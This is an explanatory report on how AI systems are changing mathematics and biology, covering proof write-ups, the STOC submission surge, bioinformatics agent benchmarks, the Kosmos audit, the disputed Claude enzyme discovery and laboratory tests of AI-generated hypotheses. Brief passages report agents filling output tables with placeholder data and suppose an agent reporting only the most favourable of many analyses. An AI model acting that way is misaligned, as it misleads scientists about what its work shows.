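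Within weeks, mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford developed one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called the proof "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, the undergraduate who had worked on Erdős problem 728, then used AI to shorten the proof to three pages. He said it became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary methods.

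Bryce Kerr, who put together another version, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Instead, he asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and returns with questions when he gets stuck. AI created the need to understand this proof, but it also made understanding it much faster.

People have also explained or built on other AI results. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction. It answers Heinz Hopf's 1947 question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which roughly means that complex numbers can serve as its coordinates in a consistent way. Liu notes that P. Engel wrote a self-contained explanation and that B. Alexeev formalised the proof in Lean. Four other mathematicians analysed the structure of the new Hadamard matrices.

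AI can also look for new proofs of old theorems, which sometimes explain more than the originals. Pharos took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in geometry. The model it ran on, GPT-6 Astra, had failed to find one without Pharos, even with expert guidance.

Many experts already cared about the results in all of these examples. OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of other results, and it's unlikely that each will attract several leading mathematicians within a month. For a more obscure result, the slow step may be finding even one person who wants to understand it.

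### Do AI texts leave out what readers need?

Readers might need less help if the original write-ups explained their methods well. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 papers by people who had worked on the same problems, including unit distances, the forced Navier–Stokes equations and Anderson's question about rings.

Ding measured six features of each text with statistical classifiers. Five used the frequency of words and two-word phrases. For example, to measure how much a text raises new questions, Ding first trained a classifier to distinguish papers about open problems from ordinary papers. The sixth, which measured connections between fields, also used the links between a text's claims, methods and objects.

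Ding then compared each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length on the same problem. The difference on each problem is

(average AI score − average human score) / (standard deviation of the human scores),

and the final figure is the average over the 11 problems. A positive number means that the AI texts scored higher.

| Feature | Difference, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
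|---|---|---|
| Closing the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Stating uncertainty and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising new questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining the method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

These numbers fit the worry that AI supplies answers without the methods and questions that lead to further research. Removing any one problem from the comparison didn't change the direction of any difference. But Ding measured only texts, so the results don't show how an AI system or a mathematician arrived at a proof. They also don't show whether research got faster.

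Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of texts. Ding selected AI texts that reported a solution or a major advance, and compared them with human papers on problems for which an AI solution or advance was reported only later. This selection would naturally lead to more emphasis on closing the problem in the AI texts and more discussion of what remained open in the human papers.

The human sample is also uneven. Of the 58 human papers, 35 are about the Navier–Stokes equations or the related Euler equations, and five of the problems have only one human paper each. A standard deviation can't be meaningfully calculated from one paper, so it's unclear how Ding scaled the differences for those five problems.

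Many of the AI texts were structured summaries rather than complete papers, and a summary has less room to explain a method. Ding repeated the comparison on the five problems that had complete AI texts. All six differences kept the same direction, but the one for closing the problem fell from 1.01 to 0.05 and the one for raising new questions fell from 1.09 to 0.11. Five of the six intervals included zero. The repeat used fewer problems and some different classifiers, so it doesn't prove that the summaries caused the gap, but it makes the large differences in the table much less convincing.

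Ding's results are therefore weak evidence that AI write-ups explain less than human ones. Even if AI write-ups do explain less, developers could probably improve them by asking for better explanations, as Kerr does when he questions a model about a proof.

### More papers than reviewers can read

The clearest sign of strain comes from theoretical computer science, a field closely related to mathematics. The public list of submissions to the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, has 1,665 entries, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Two other conferences in the field also received more submissions than a year earlier, with increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS.

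STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* blames AI for much of the problem. The committee writes that people can now produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions at a conference or suggest what to work on next. The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
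- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Authors must send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but should disclose it.

STOC asks for the video because a correct paper no longer shows that its authors understand it. At least one author must be visible, and AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

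But the videos also give reviewers more to get through, although watching them is optional. At 20 minutes each, 1,665 videos would last 555 hours. The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, compared with about eight for 800 submissions.

Researchers are producing more papers, but the higher submission count doesn't mean the field is learning twice as much. The committee expects many of the extra papers to be mediocre. If it is right, reviewers will have to spend more time finding each good one.

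The extra papers may not delay decisions, because STOC set the submission deadline at 2 November and promised answers by 1 February. Reviewers have the same three months for 1,665 papers as they would for 800, so each paper will get less attention unless AI makes reviewing about twice as fast.

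## How well do language models analyse biological data?

Language models now do well on short biological analyses that have a definite answer. They do worse on studies with many steps, and they seem weakest at explaining what the results mean. Even a routine analysis involves several steps and some interpretation.

### One analysis, step by step

Suppose a biologist wants to know which genes are more or less active in people with a lung disease. She has sequenced RNA from the lung cells of ten patients and ten healthy people. The resulting table shows how many RNA molecules were counted from each of about 20,000 genes in each cell. More RNA from a gene means the gene is more active.

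She starts by cleaning the data. In dying cells, an unusually large share of the RNA often comes from mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, so she drops every cell where this share is above 10%. A program can check that she applied the rule, but not that 10% is the right limit, because some healthy cells have many mitochondria. Swapped samples are easier to catch because, for example, a sample from a man should contain RNA from genes on the Y chromosome.

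Next she normalises the counts, because the machine picks up more RNA from some cells than from others. If a gene has 4 counts out of 2,000 in one cell and 10 out of 5,000 in another, it is equally active in both, at 20 per 10,000. Anyone can check this arithmetic. Correcting for differences between laboratory sessions requires more judgement and is sometimes impossible. If she processed all the patients' cells in March and all the healthy people's cells in April, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from differences between the two sessions.

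She then pools each person's cells and tests every gene. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the disease had no effect on the gene. She has to decide which test to use and whether to adjust for age or smoking. Another analyst who makes the same choices with the same data should get the same p-values.

Finally, she interprets the list. Perhaps many genes involved in inflammation are more active in the patients. Inflammation could be a cause of the disease, a result of it, or a side effect of the patients' medicines. The patients' samples might also just contain more immune cells. She can check this last explanation by counting cell types, but testing the others requires more data or wet-lab experiments.

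Small mistakes before any of these steps can ruin the result. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that looks up a gene's position in the wrong "genome build" (a version of the reference map of human DNA). *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tested agents on standard analyses from start to finish. Leading agents usually completed them, but sometimes chose input files carelessly and did too little to check the inputs. These errors are hard to notice because the code still runs and produces a plausible list of genes.

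### How to get 1,000 discoveries from nothing

Biologists often count a p-value below 0.05 as a positive result. If the disease affects none of the 20,000 genes, each gene still has a 5% chance of passing, so the biologist should expect

20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000

false hits. The test works like a checker with a false acceptance rate of 5%, and she is running it 20,000 times.

The problem remains even if some of the genes really do differ. Suppose 500 do, and the test detects 80% of them. She then gets 400 true hits and about 975 false ones from the other 19,500 genes, so about 71% of her hits are false.

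The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 20,000 genes, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025. This keeps the chance of any false hits below 5%, but it misses many real differences.

Most gene studies instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false hits. The analyst ranks the genes from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last rank k at which

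p ≤ (k / 20,000) × 0.05.

She then accepts every gene up to that rank. For example, the 100th gene qualifies if its p-value is 0.00025 or less. About 20,000 × 0.00025 = 5 genes would have a p-value that low by chance alone, so about 5 of the 100 accepted genes are probably false positives.

Either correction takes one line of code, but it only covers the tests within one analysis. An agent that cleans the data in 20 different ways and reports the version with the most hits has run 400,000 tests. Nobody can correct for the other 19 versions without knowing about them. This was a problem when people did every analysis by hand, but it is worse now that an agent can finish another version in 15 minutes, as Miao and colleagues' agents did.

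### Turning analyses into questions with fixed answers

BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse and its collaborators released in 2025, tests agents on analyses that experts have already done. A question about the lung study might require the agent to remove cells with over 10% mitochondrial RNA, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method, and count the genes that are more active in patients. The agent gets the data, writes and runs code, and gives its answer. A language model then compares that answer with the expert's (*Rethinking the AI Scientist*, 2026). In the original multiple-choice version, another language model reads the agent's answer and code and picks the matching option.

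When BixBench came out, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only about 17% of the open questions correctly. By September 2026 the best score was 82.4% (169 of 205 questions), according to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which comes from the developers of the top-scoring system. That system beat the next best by 7.3 percentage points. The scores from the two dates aren't strictly comparable because the original BixBench had nearly 300 questions, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

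Each question covers only a small part of a study. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the analysis of a whole published study from its raw data. It used 20 studies, 16 of which involved gene activity, and asked for 138 outputs in total, such as tables of genes that differ between two groups. A program scored each output's similarity to the published one. Outputs scoring at least 0.80 passed, because experts had judged that outputs this similar preserved the main biological meaning.

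| Model | Average share of outputs that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 47% |
| GLM 5.2 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 lost points because it put some of its results in the wrong file format on three tasks. These scores date from August 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Agents did much worse on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, where only 10% of outputs passed. The pass rate was 30% for outputs one step away from the raw data, 44% for those two steps away, and 24% for those three or more steps away. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over a long analysis, but this alone can't explain why agents did better at two steps than at one. Perhaps some early errors are too small to change the later results.

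Many of the worst attempts failed for reasons that have little to do with biology. The agent stopped early, kept repeating a failing step, or filled a table with placeholder data. Of the 65 best attempts, only one stopped early and none got stuck in a loop.

The agent's score of 48% comes from comparing its results with the published ones, not with those of other scientists attempting the same task, so it doesn't mean that the agent is half as good as a biologist. A biologist following the same instructions might not reproduce everything either, and the published results may contain mistakes.

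### What fixed answers leave out

Koch and colleagues told the agents which programs, settings and filters to use so that their work could be graded automatically. Otherwise an agent could choose an equally good method and fail because its table was somewhat different. The agents therefore didn't have to make most of the decisions that required judgement in the lung study, and they never had to decide which question was worth asking.

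One way to test judgement is to simulate the data, so that the test's designers know the correct answer whatever method the agent uses. Koch and colleagues describe one such benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, which has 129 problems in genetics and medicine. The agent gets little guidance and data that may contain errors, and must make 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions. The benchmark's designers estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours per problem.

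Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, tested explanations by simulation. They took mechanisms from published papers in 14 scientific fields and used them to generate outcomes for real datasets. An agent studied part of the data and wrote an explanation, in its own words, of what produced the outcomes. Another language model, which saw only this explanation, then predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could check these predictions automatically.

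The agents' explanations fell well short of the true mechanisms. Xie and colleagues had replaced names that could remind an agent of a particular paper or subject. This stops agents from reciting an explanation they have read, but it also stops them from using background knowledge that a scientist would normally use. Agents might therefore do better in real research, where the names are not hidden.

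Anthropic's BioMysteryBench compares language models with human experts. *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* explains that the company built it partly because several widely used science benchmarks date from when models were only chatbots. Anthropic concluded that current models were on a par with the experts, but *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* reports that the models were less consistent on problems that people found difficult. On problems that people could solve, the best models tended to be right in all five attempts or in none. On the difficult problems, many more of the correct answers came from problems that a model solved only once or twice in five attempts.

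A model like this would be least reliable on the problems that a biologist can't solve herself, which are the ones she most needs help with. If she ran it several times, conflicting answers would at least show her that it is unreliable on that problem, but she would have no answer key to check which one was right.

### Biomni's tests against experts

Researchers at Stanford University developed Biomni, an agent that scientists can use on their own data, and published it in *Science* in 2026. According to Moran in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, they started from the view that discovery is getting slower and more expensive even though the number of tools, papers and datasets is growing fast.

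Much of the work on Biomni went into its tools. The team used a language model to list the tools and databases required by the methods in 2,500 recent papers from 25 areas of biomedicine. The version in the team's 2025 preprint had 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. When a scientist makes a request, Biomni selects the tools it needs and writes a plan. It then writes code for a step, runs it, reads the output and changes the plan if necessary.

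In the preprint, Biomni did about as well as human experts on two sets of questions from LAB-Bench, an earlier FutureHouse benchmark. It scored 74.4% on questions that require searching databases (experts scored 74.7%) and 81.9% on questions about DNA and protein sequences (experts scored 78.8%). These questions all have fixed answers, so they don't test much judgement.

The team also tested Biomni on larger tasks. It designed an experiment to insert a piece of DNA into another DNA molecule, and in a blind evaluation its design was as good as that of a scientist with more than five years' experience. It also analysed over 450 files of data from wearable devices in 35 minutes. The team estimated that this would take an expert three weeks, but this is weaker evidence than a timed comparison.

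In another trial, Biomni analysed gene activity in about 336,000 cells from human embryos. It found known relationships between genes, which suggests that the analysis worked, and proposed some new ones that still need laboratory tests.

The right tools weren't always enough. When the team used Biomni to help diagnose rare diseases, Claude, the model behind it, approached the cases quite differently from a clinician. According to Anthropic, the team interviewed an expert, wrote down each step of the expert's diagnostic procedure and taught it to the model, which then did well. At least some of what looks like judgement can therefore be written as instructions, though this requires someone who already has that judgement.

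### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, an agent system from the company Edison Scientific, gets a dataset and a broad research goal instead of a specific question. It works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing data and reading papers, and writes a report in which every statement cites the code or paper that supports it. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

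Kosmos's reports have no answer key, so the system's developers asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from them (Mitchener et al., *Kosmos*, 2025).

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

A synthesis statement combines and interprets results, like the biologist's conclusion about inflammation. Kosmos was much less accurate in these statements than when it reported its code's results. With only 19 synthesis statements, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but a gap this large between synthesis and data analysis is unlikely to be chance.

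Edison Scientific itself warned that Kosmos often pursued results that were statistically significant but scientifically unimportant. Correcting for multiple testing doesn't help, because the results may be real.

Even 85.5% accuracy is low if a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five data analysis statements whose errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.855⁵, or about 46%. Readers can find the wrong statements by checking the code and papers that the reports cite, but this takes work. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did about six months of their own work, but it isn't clear how much of that time they would spend checking its reports.

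Kosmos has also produced some findings that hold up well. Koch and colleagues note that three of its seven highlighted discoveries matched results that other scientists had reached independently but had either not yet published or posted only as preprints. Better models have come out since the audit in 2025, so a new one would probably find fewer errors.

### The CRISPR-like pattern in viruses

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a result from a much larger search. It introduced the company's new biology laboratory and described an enzyme system that Claude had "autonomously discovered" in viruses that infect bacteria.

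The discovery of CRISPR began with a similar observation. Biologists noticed an unusual repeating pattern in the DNA of some bacteria, which turned out to be part of a defence against viruses. Short sequences between the repeats guide an enzyme to matching DNA, which the enzyme cuts. Researchers later turned this system into a tool for editing genes. Any new system with a similar layout is therefore interesting, although it may not have a similar function.

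The agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the 20 that looked most interesting. The search took 949 agent sessions and about 21.5 hours, according to the technical report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

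One agent found a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to find the repeats and an adjacent partner gene.

Human scientists then tested the system in the laboratory. When a virus carrying ART infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the cells copied the repeats into distinct short RNA molecules. This suggests that the repeats have a function but doesn't show what it is.

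### Who found it, and does it count as a discovery?

Anyone with the virus's DNA sequence can check that the repeats exist. It is much harder to check that nobody had noticed them before.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had found the enzymes, which it nicknamed "jumbotrons", in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. They hadn't published any of this, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on these conversations. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he has stopped using Claude.

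Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Recul reports that Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove it did. He thinks the search more likely relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

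Both accounts of who found the repeats could be true, since two teams can find the same pattern independently. A similar question arose in mathematics when some Erdős problems turned out to have old solutions, but mathematicians could settle it by pointing to a paper. Outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's work with Anthropic's because his is unpublished. Other researchers also knew about these enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers in the field were aware of such systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found something similar in some ways.

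If Mestre is right, the finding is less original but is better evidence that the agents analysed the data well, because in less than a day they would have picked out a pattern that specialists had independently considered worth studying for over a year.

It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did on its own. According to Anthropic's announcement, the scientists provided only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes a stage after the search in which people directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei himself said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them.

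Finkelstein's description seems too modest for the search, because the agents had to decide, without an answer key, which of thousands of candidates looked unusual. But one good candidate doesn't show how good their judgement was overall. That would require knowing how many of the other 19 reports were worth following up and how many interesting systems the agents had discarded.

Some biologists objected that finding an odd pattern isn't much of a discovery. Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that noticing a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. But Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

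Harrington's standard may be too strict, since CRISPR was also an unexplained pattern at first, and somebody had to notice it before anyone could study it. But he is right that most of the work is still to come. Anthropic's researchers haven't shown that ART edits genes, or even that its reverse transcriptase is active. More computer searches may give clues about what the system does for the virus, but biologists will probably have to disable its parts one at a time to find out.

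## Do AI-generated hypotheses hold up in the laboratory, and does biology move faster?

Patterns in existing data can suggest what a gene or a drug does, but somebody has to run a new experiment to check. Several groups have tested AI-generated hypotheses this way, and some held up. However, the published tests of the three systems described here used only cells or miniature tissues, and nobody seems to have measured whether biology as a whole has become faster.

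### Four grades of confirmation

"Confirmed in the laboratory" can mean very different things:

1. **Agreement with unpublished results.** The AI proposes something that scientists have already found but not yet published. This shows that the system can reach a correct idea without copying it from their paper, but it adds nothing new to biology.
2. **An effect in cells.** A drug kills cancer cells in a dish, for example. Such tests take days or weeks, but a dish has no liver to break the drug down and no other organs for it to harm.
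3. **An effect in animals.** The drug works in a whole body, though a mouse with an artificial disease can respond differently from a person with the real one.
4. **Benefit to patients.** People who receive the drug do better than similar people who don't.

A result at one grade doesn't establish the next. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes stating each result together with the stronger claim it doesn't support. If a drug suggested by AI works in a cell test, the result supports the hypothesis under the conditions of the test but doesn't make the drug a proven therapy.

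### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal in plain English and returns a ranked list of hypotheses, with experiments to test them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that all run on the model Gemini 2.0:

1. A generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
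2. A reflection agent reviews them, first quickly and then with a literature search, and rejects those that are flawed or already known.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives them chess-style ratings, which start at 1,200.
4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.
5. A meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

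A scientist can give the system ideas or objections at any time. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran longer. But the ratings come from matches between hypotheses that a language model judges, so a high rating only shows that the model favored a hypothesis's arguments over those of its rivals.

Human experts were less impressed. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5.

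The laboratory tests are better evidence. The largest set was on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The team restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and gave oncologists its top 30 candidates. The oncologists picked five, and three of those reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish.

The most potent drug was binimetinib, a melanoma treatment. It worked at very low concentrations, down to 2 nanomolar, in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, while cells without leukaemia tolerated much higher concentrations.

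However, a phase II trial had already tested binimetinib in leukaemia patients and found that, on its own, it did little for heavily treated patients whose cancer had a certain kind of mutation and had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist instead proposed using it as part of a patient's first treatment. Yet when the team asked the system which patients would suit the drug, it picked frail, heavily treated ones, on the grounds that binimetinib avoids some dangerous drug interactions. That may be true, but these patients seem similar to those the drug had failed to help in the earlier trial.

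In a second test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. These are the concentrations that produced half of the maximum effect:

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (no leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
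| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

The team emphasises the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the non-leukaemia cells. But the last two leukaemia lines needed five to ten times as much KIRA6 as the non-leukaemia cells, so a dose strong enough to treat those lines would probably do more harm to other cells.

The team also tested seven drug combinations in two of the leukaemia lines. The drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects in one line, but the results were mixed in the other, where some weakened each other's.

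Three out of five and one out of three are promising results, but experts chose which candidates to test, so these aren't success rates for Co-Scientist alone. It's also unclear how many drugs picked by an oncologist without AI, or even at random, would have harmed the same cells.

A separate project looked for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist suggested targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and experts selected three. According to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, drugs aimed at two of the three targets reduced fibrosis in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Organoids resemble an organ more closely than a flat layer of cells does. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

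In the last case, Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation matched unpublished results. Microbiologists had studied pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes between many species of bacteria. These pieces form virus-like shells, and the team had found that the pieces use the tails of different viruses to enter different species. Given only a little background, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

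This is good evidence that the system can find a correct hypothesis. But the microbiologists had given it a question they knew had an answer, and finding such a question is often a large part of research. The two days also didn't include the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right.

### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

Robin, from FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle because it also analyses the results and uses them to plan the next experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, together with the Co-Scientist paper.

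Robin started with only the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, and found a way to test drugs against each one in cells. A language model compared these options in pairs, and the top-ranked one was to help a layer of cells behind the retina swallow and digest waste. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them the same way.

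Human researchers tested each of the top five candidates on cells. They added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, then measured the glow. Robin had recommended fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what the tested cells swallow in the eye, but beads were easier to get.

One drug, Y-27632, made the cells take up more beads. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and its analysis showed that a gene for pumping fats out of the cell had become three times as active. It also suggested more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, another eye disease. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the team tested ten drugs in the first round too, so the number of candidates is slightly uncertain.

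The size of the effect is less certain. In the 2025 preprint, Robin calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an increase, but a fourfold difference in its size would matter to anyone choosing between drugs. A later newsletter article, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold.

Ghareeb and colleagues found that nobody had proposed using this type of drug to treat dry macular degeneration through its effect on waste removal. But part of the idea was already in print, in a paper from Robin's literature search showing that Y-27632 helps retinal cells that are bad at swallowing waste. Robin's contribution was to connect that finding to the disease and then find a similar drug already used in the eye.

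FutureHouse has since reported that tests in cells taken more directly from human retinas support the findings. These cells are a better model than the standard cell line used in the first experiments, but the new tests were still done in a dish.

### Yeast experiments run by robots

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, robots did most of the laboratory work as well. The system, a descendant of Adam, studies baker's yeast. According to *Genesis* (2024), it uses the hardware of Adam's successor, Eve, which had earlier found that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

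In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) generated hypotheses with a logic program and a statistical model, without relying on a language model. The logic program searched about 60,000 known facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical model linked these patterns to amino acid levels in cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, such as "yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better".

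The language model GPT-4o then designed an experiment to test a hypothesis. One agent wrote several plans, a second picked the best and a third turned it into instructions for machines. After a person checked the plan for safety, robots mixed the ingredients, grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared samples for chemical analysis. Each plan included a control, usually a different amino acid that shouldn't have the predicted effect.

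The results supported the caffeine hypothesis. Caffeine alone cut growth by about half, and each added dose of arginine made the caffeine more harmful. The control amino acid had a smaller effect.

The team reports results for nine hypotheses. In three, yeast growth changed in the predicted direction. Each hypothesis also predicted that adding a substance would raise its level inside the cells, but both predictions held only for the caffeine hypothesis. In the other two cases, growth changed as predicted but the substance's level inside the cells didn't clearly rise, so the proposed explanations are probably incomplete.

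The system had predicted that the amino acid glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but glutamate had the opposite effect. An automatic analysis of the data then pointed to a related substance, aminoadipate, which did partly protect yeast from the acid in a new experiment. The system tested another hypothesis against data already in its database instead of running a new experiment, and the data didn't support the hypothesis.

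### How far the findings got

| Finding | Tried | Worked | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, approved drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 | Cells |
| Co-Scientist, drugs new to leukaemia | 3 | 1 | Cells |
| Co-Scientist, types of drug for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 | Organoids |
| Co-Scientist, spread of resistance genes | Top-ranked hypothesis | Yes | Agreement with unpublished results |
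| Robin, drugs for macular degeneration | 5, then 10 | At least 2 | Cells |
| Chalmers, growth of yeast | 9 | 3 | Cells |

The yeast findings are the closest to finished, because they are claims about yeast and the team tested them in yeast. The medical findings still have to pass the two hardest grades. Doctors already know a lot about how safe existing drugs are in people, so a trial of ripasudil could start sooner than a trial of a newly invented molecule. It could still show that the drug doesn't help patients see.

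All three systems also used models that are now old. Newer models would probably suggest better candidates, but they wouldn't shorten the 20 hours the yeast needs to grow.

### Help at the bench

Language models might also speed up experiments by advising the people who do them. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main series of tasks, not a statistically significant difference. The language-model group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

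Robots could do much of this manual work, and they can run around the clock. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known robotic laboratories, though it makes new materials and doesn't do biology. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work stops. The laboratory then alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep, to look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

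People can also misread a robot's results even when the robot works perfectly. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

At Chalmers, people still prepared stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved files between computers that weren't connected. These tasks require little thought, but someone has to be there to do them. The team believes better robots and a better laboratory layout could remove most of these steps.

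Published speeds don't show how reliable such laboratories are. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend reporting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. For example, a robot might attempt 1,000 experiments in a week, of which 800 run properly, ten give an interesting result and two give the same result when repeated. The laboratory could truthfully advertise 1,000 experiments a week, although a biologist would care most about the two confirmed results.

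### Why feedback is the constraint

A search improves when each attempt can build on the results of the last. For example, an experiment that takes two weeks allows 26 successive rounds a year, while a check that takes ten minutes allows about 52,000.

Running many experiments at once helps only partly. The robot Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. If results take two weeks, it will have started 14,000 experiments before it can learn anything from the first. That is fine for trying every drug on a list, but it works less well if the right second experiment depends on the result of the first.

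Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts on each mathematical problem, at a cost of about $500 per problem. If each attempt were a two-week laboratory experiment, the 50 rounds would take almost two years, even with all the experiments in a round running at once. At a hypothetical $100 per experiment, the total would be $2.56 million. Robin's search for an eye drug, by comparison, had two rounds of drug tests.

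Biological feedback is also harder to interpret. If a drug has no effect on cells, the hypothesis may be wrong, the dose may be too low, or a robot may have dispensed the wrong liquid. Xu and colleagues point out that a single score can't show whether an experiment was badly chosen or badly executed, since either lowers it. A system that learns from such a score might abandon a good idea because a blocked tube spoiled the experiment.

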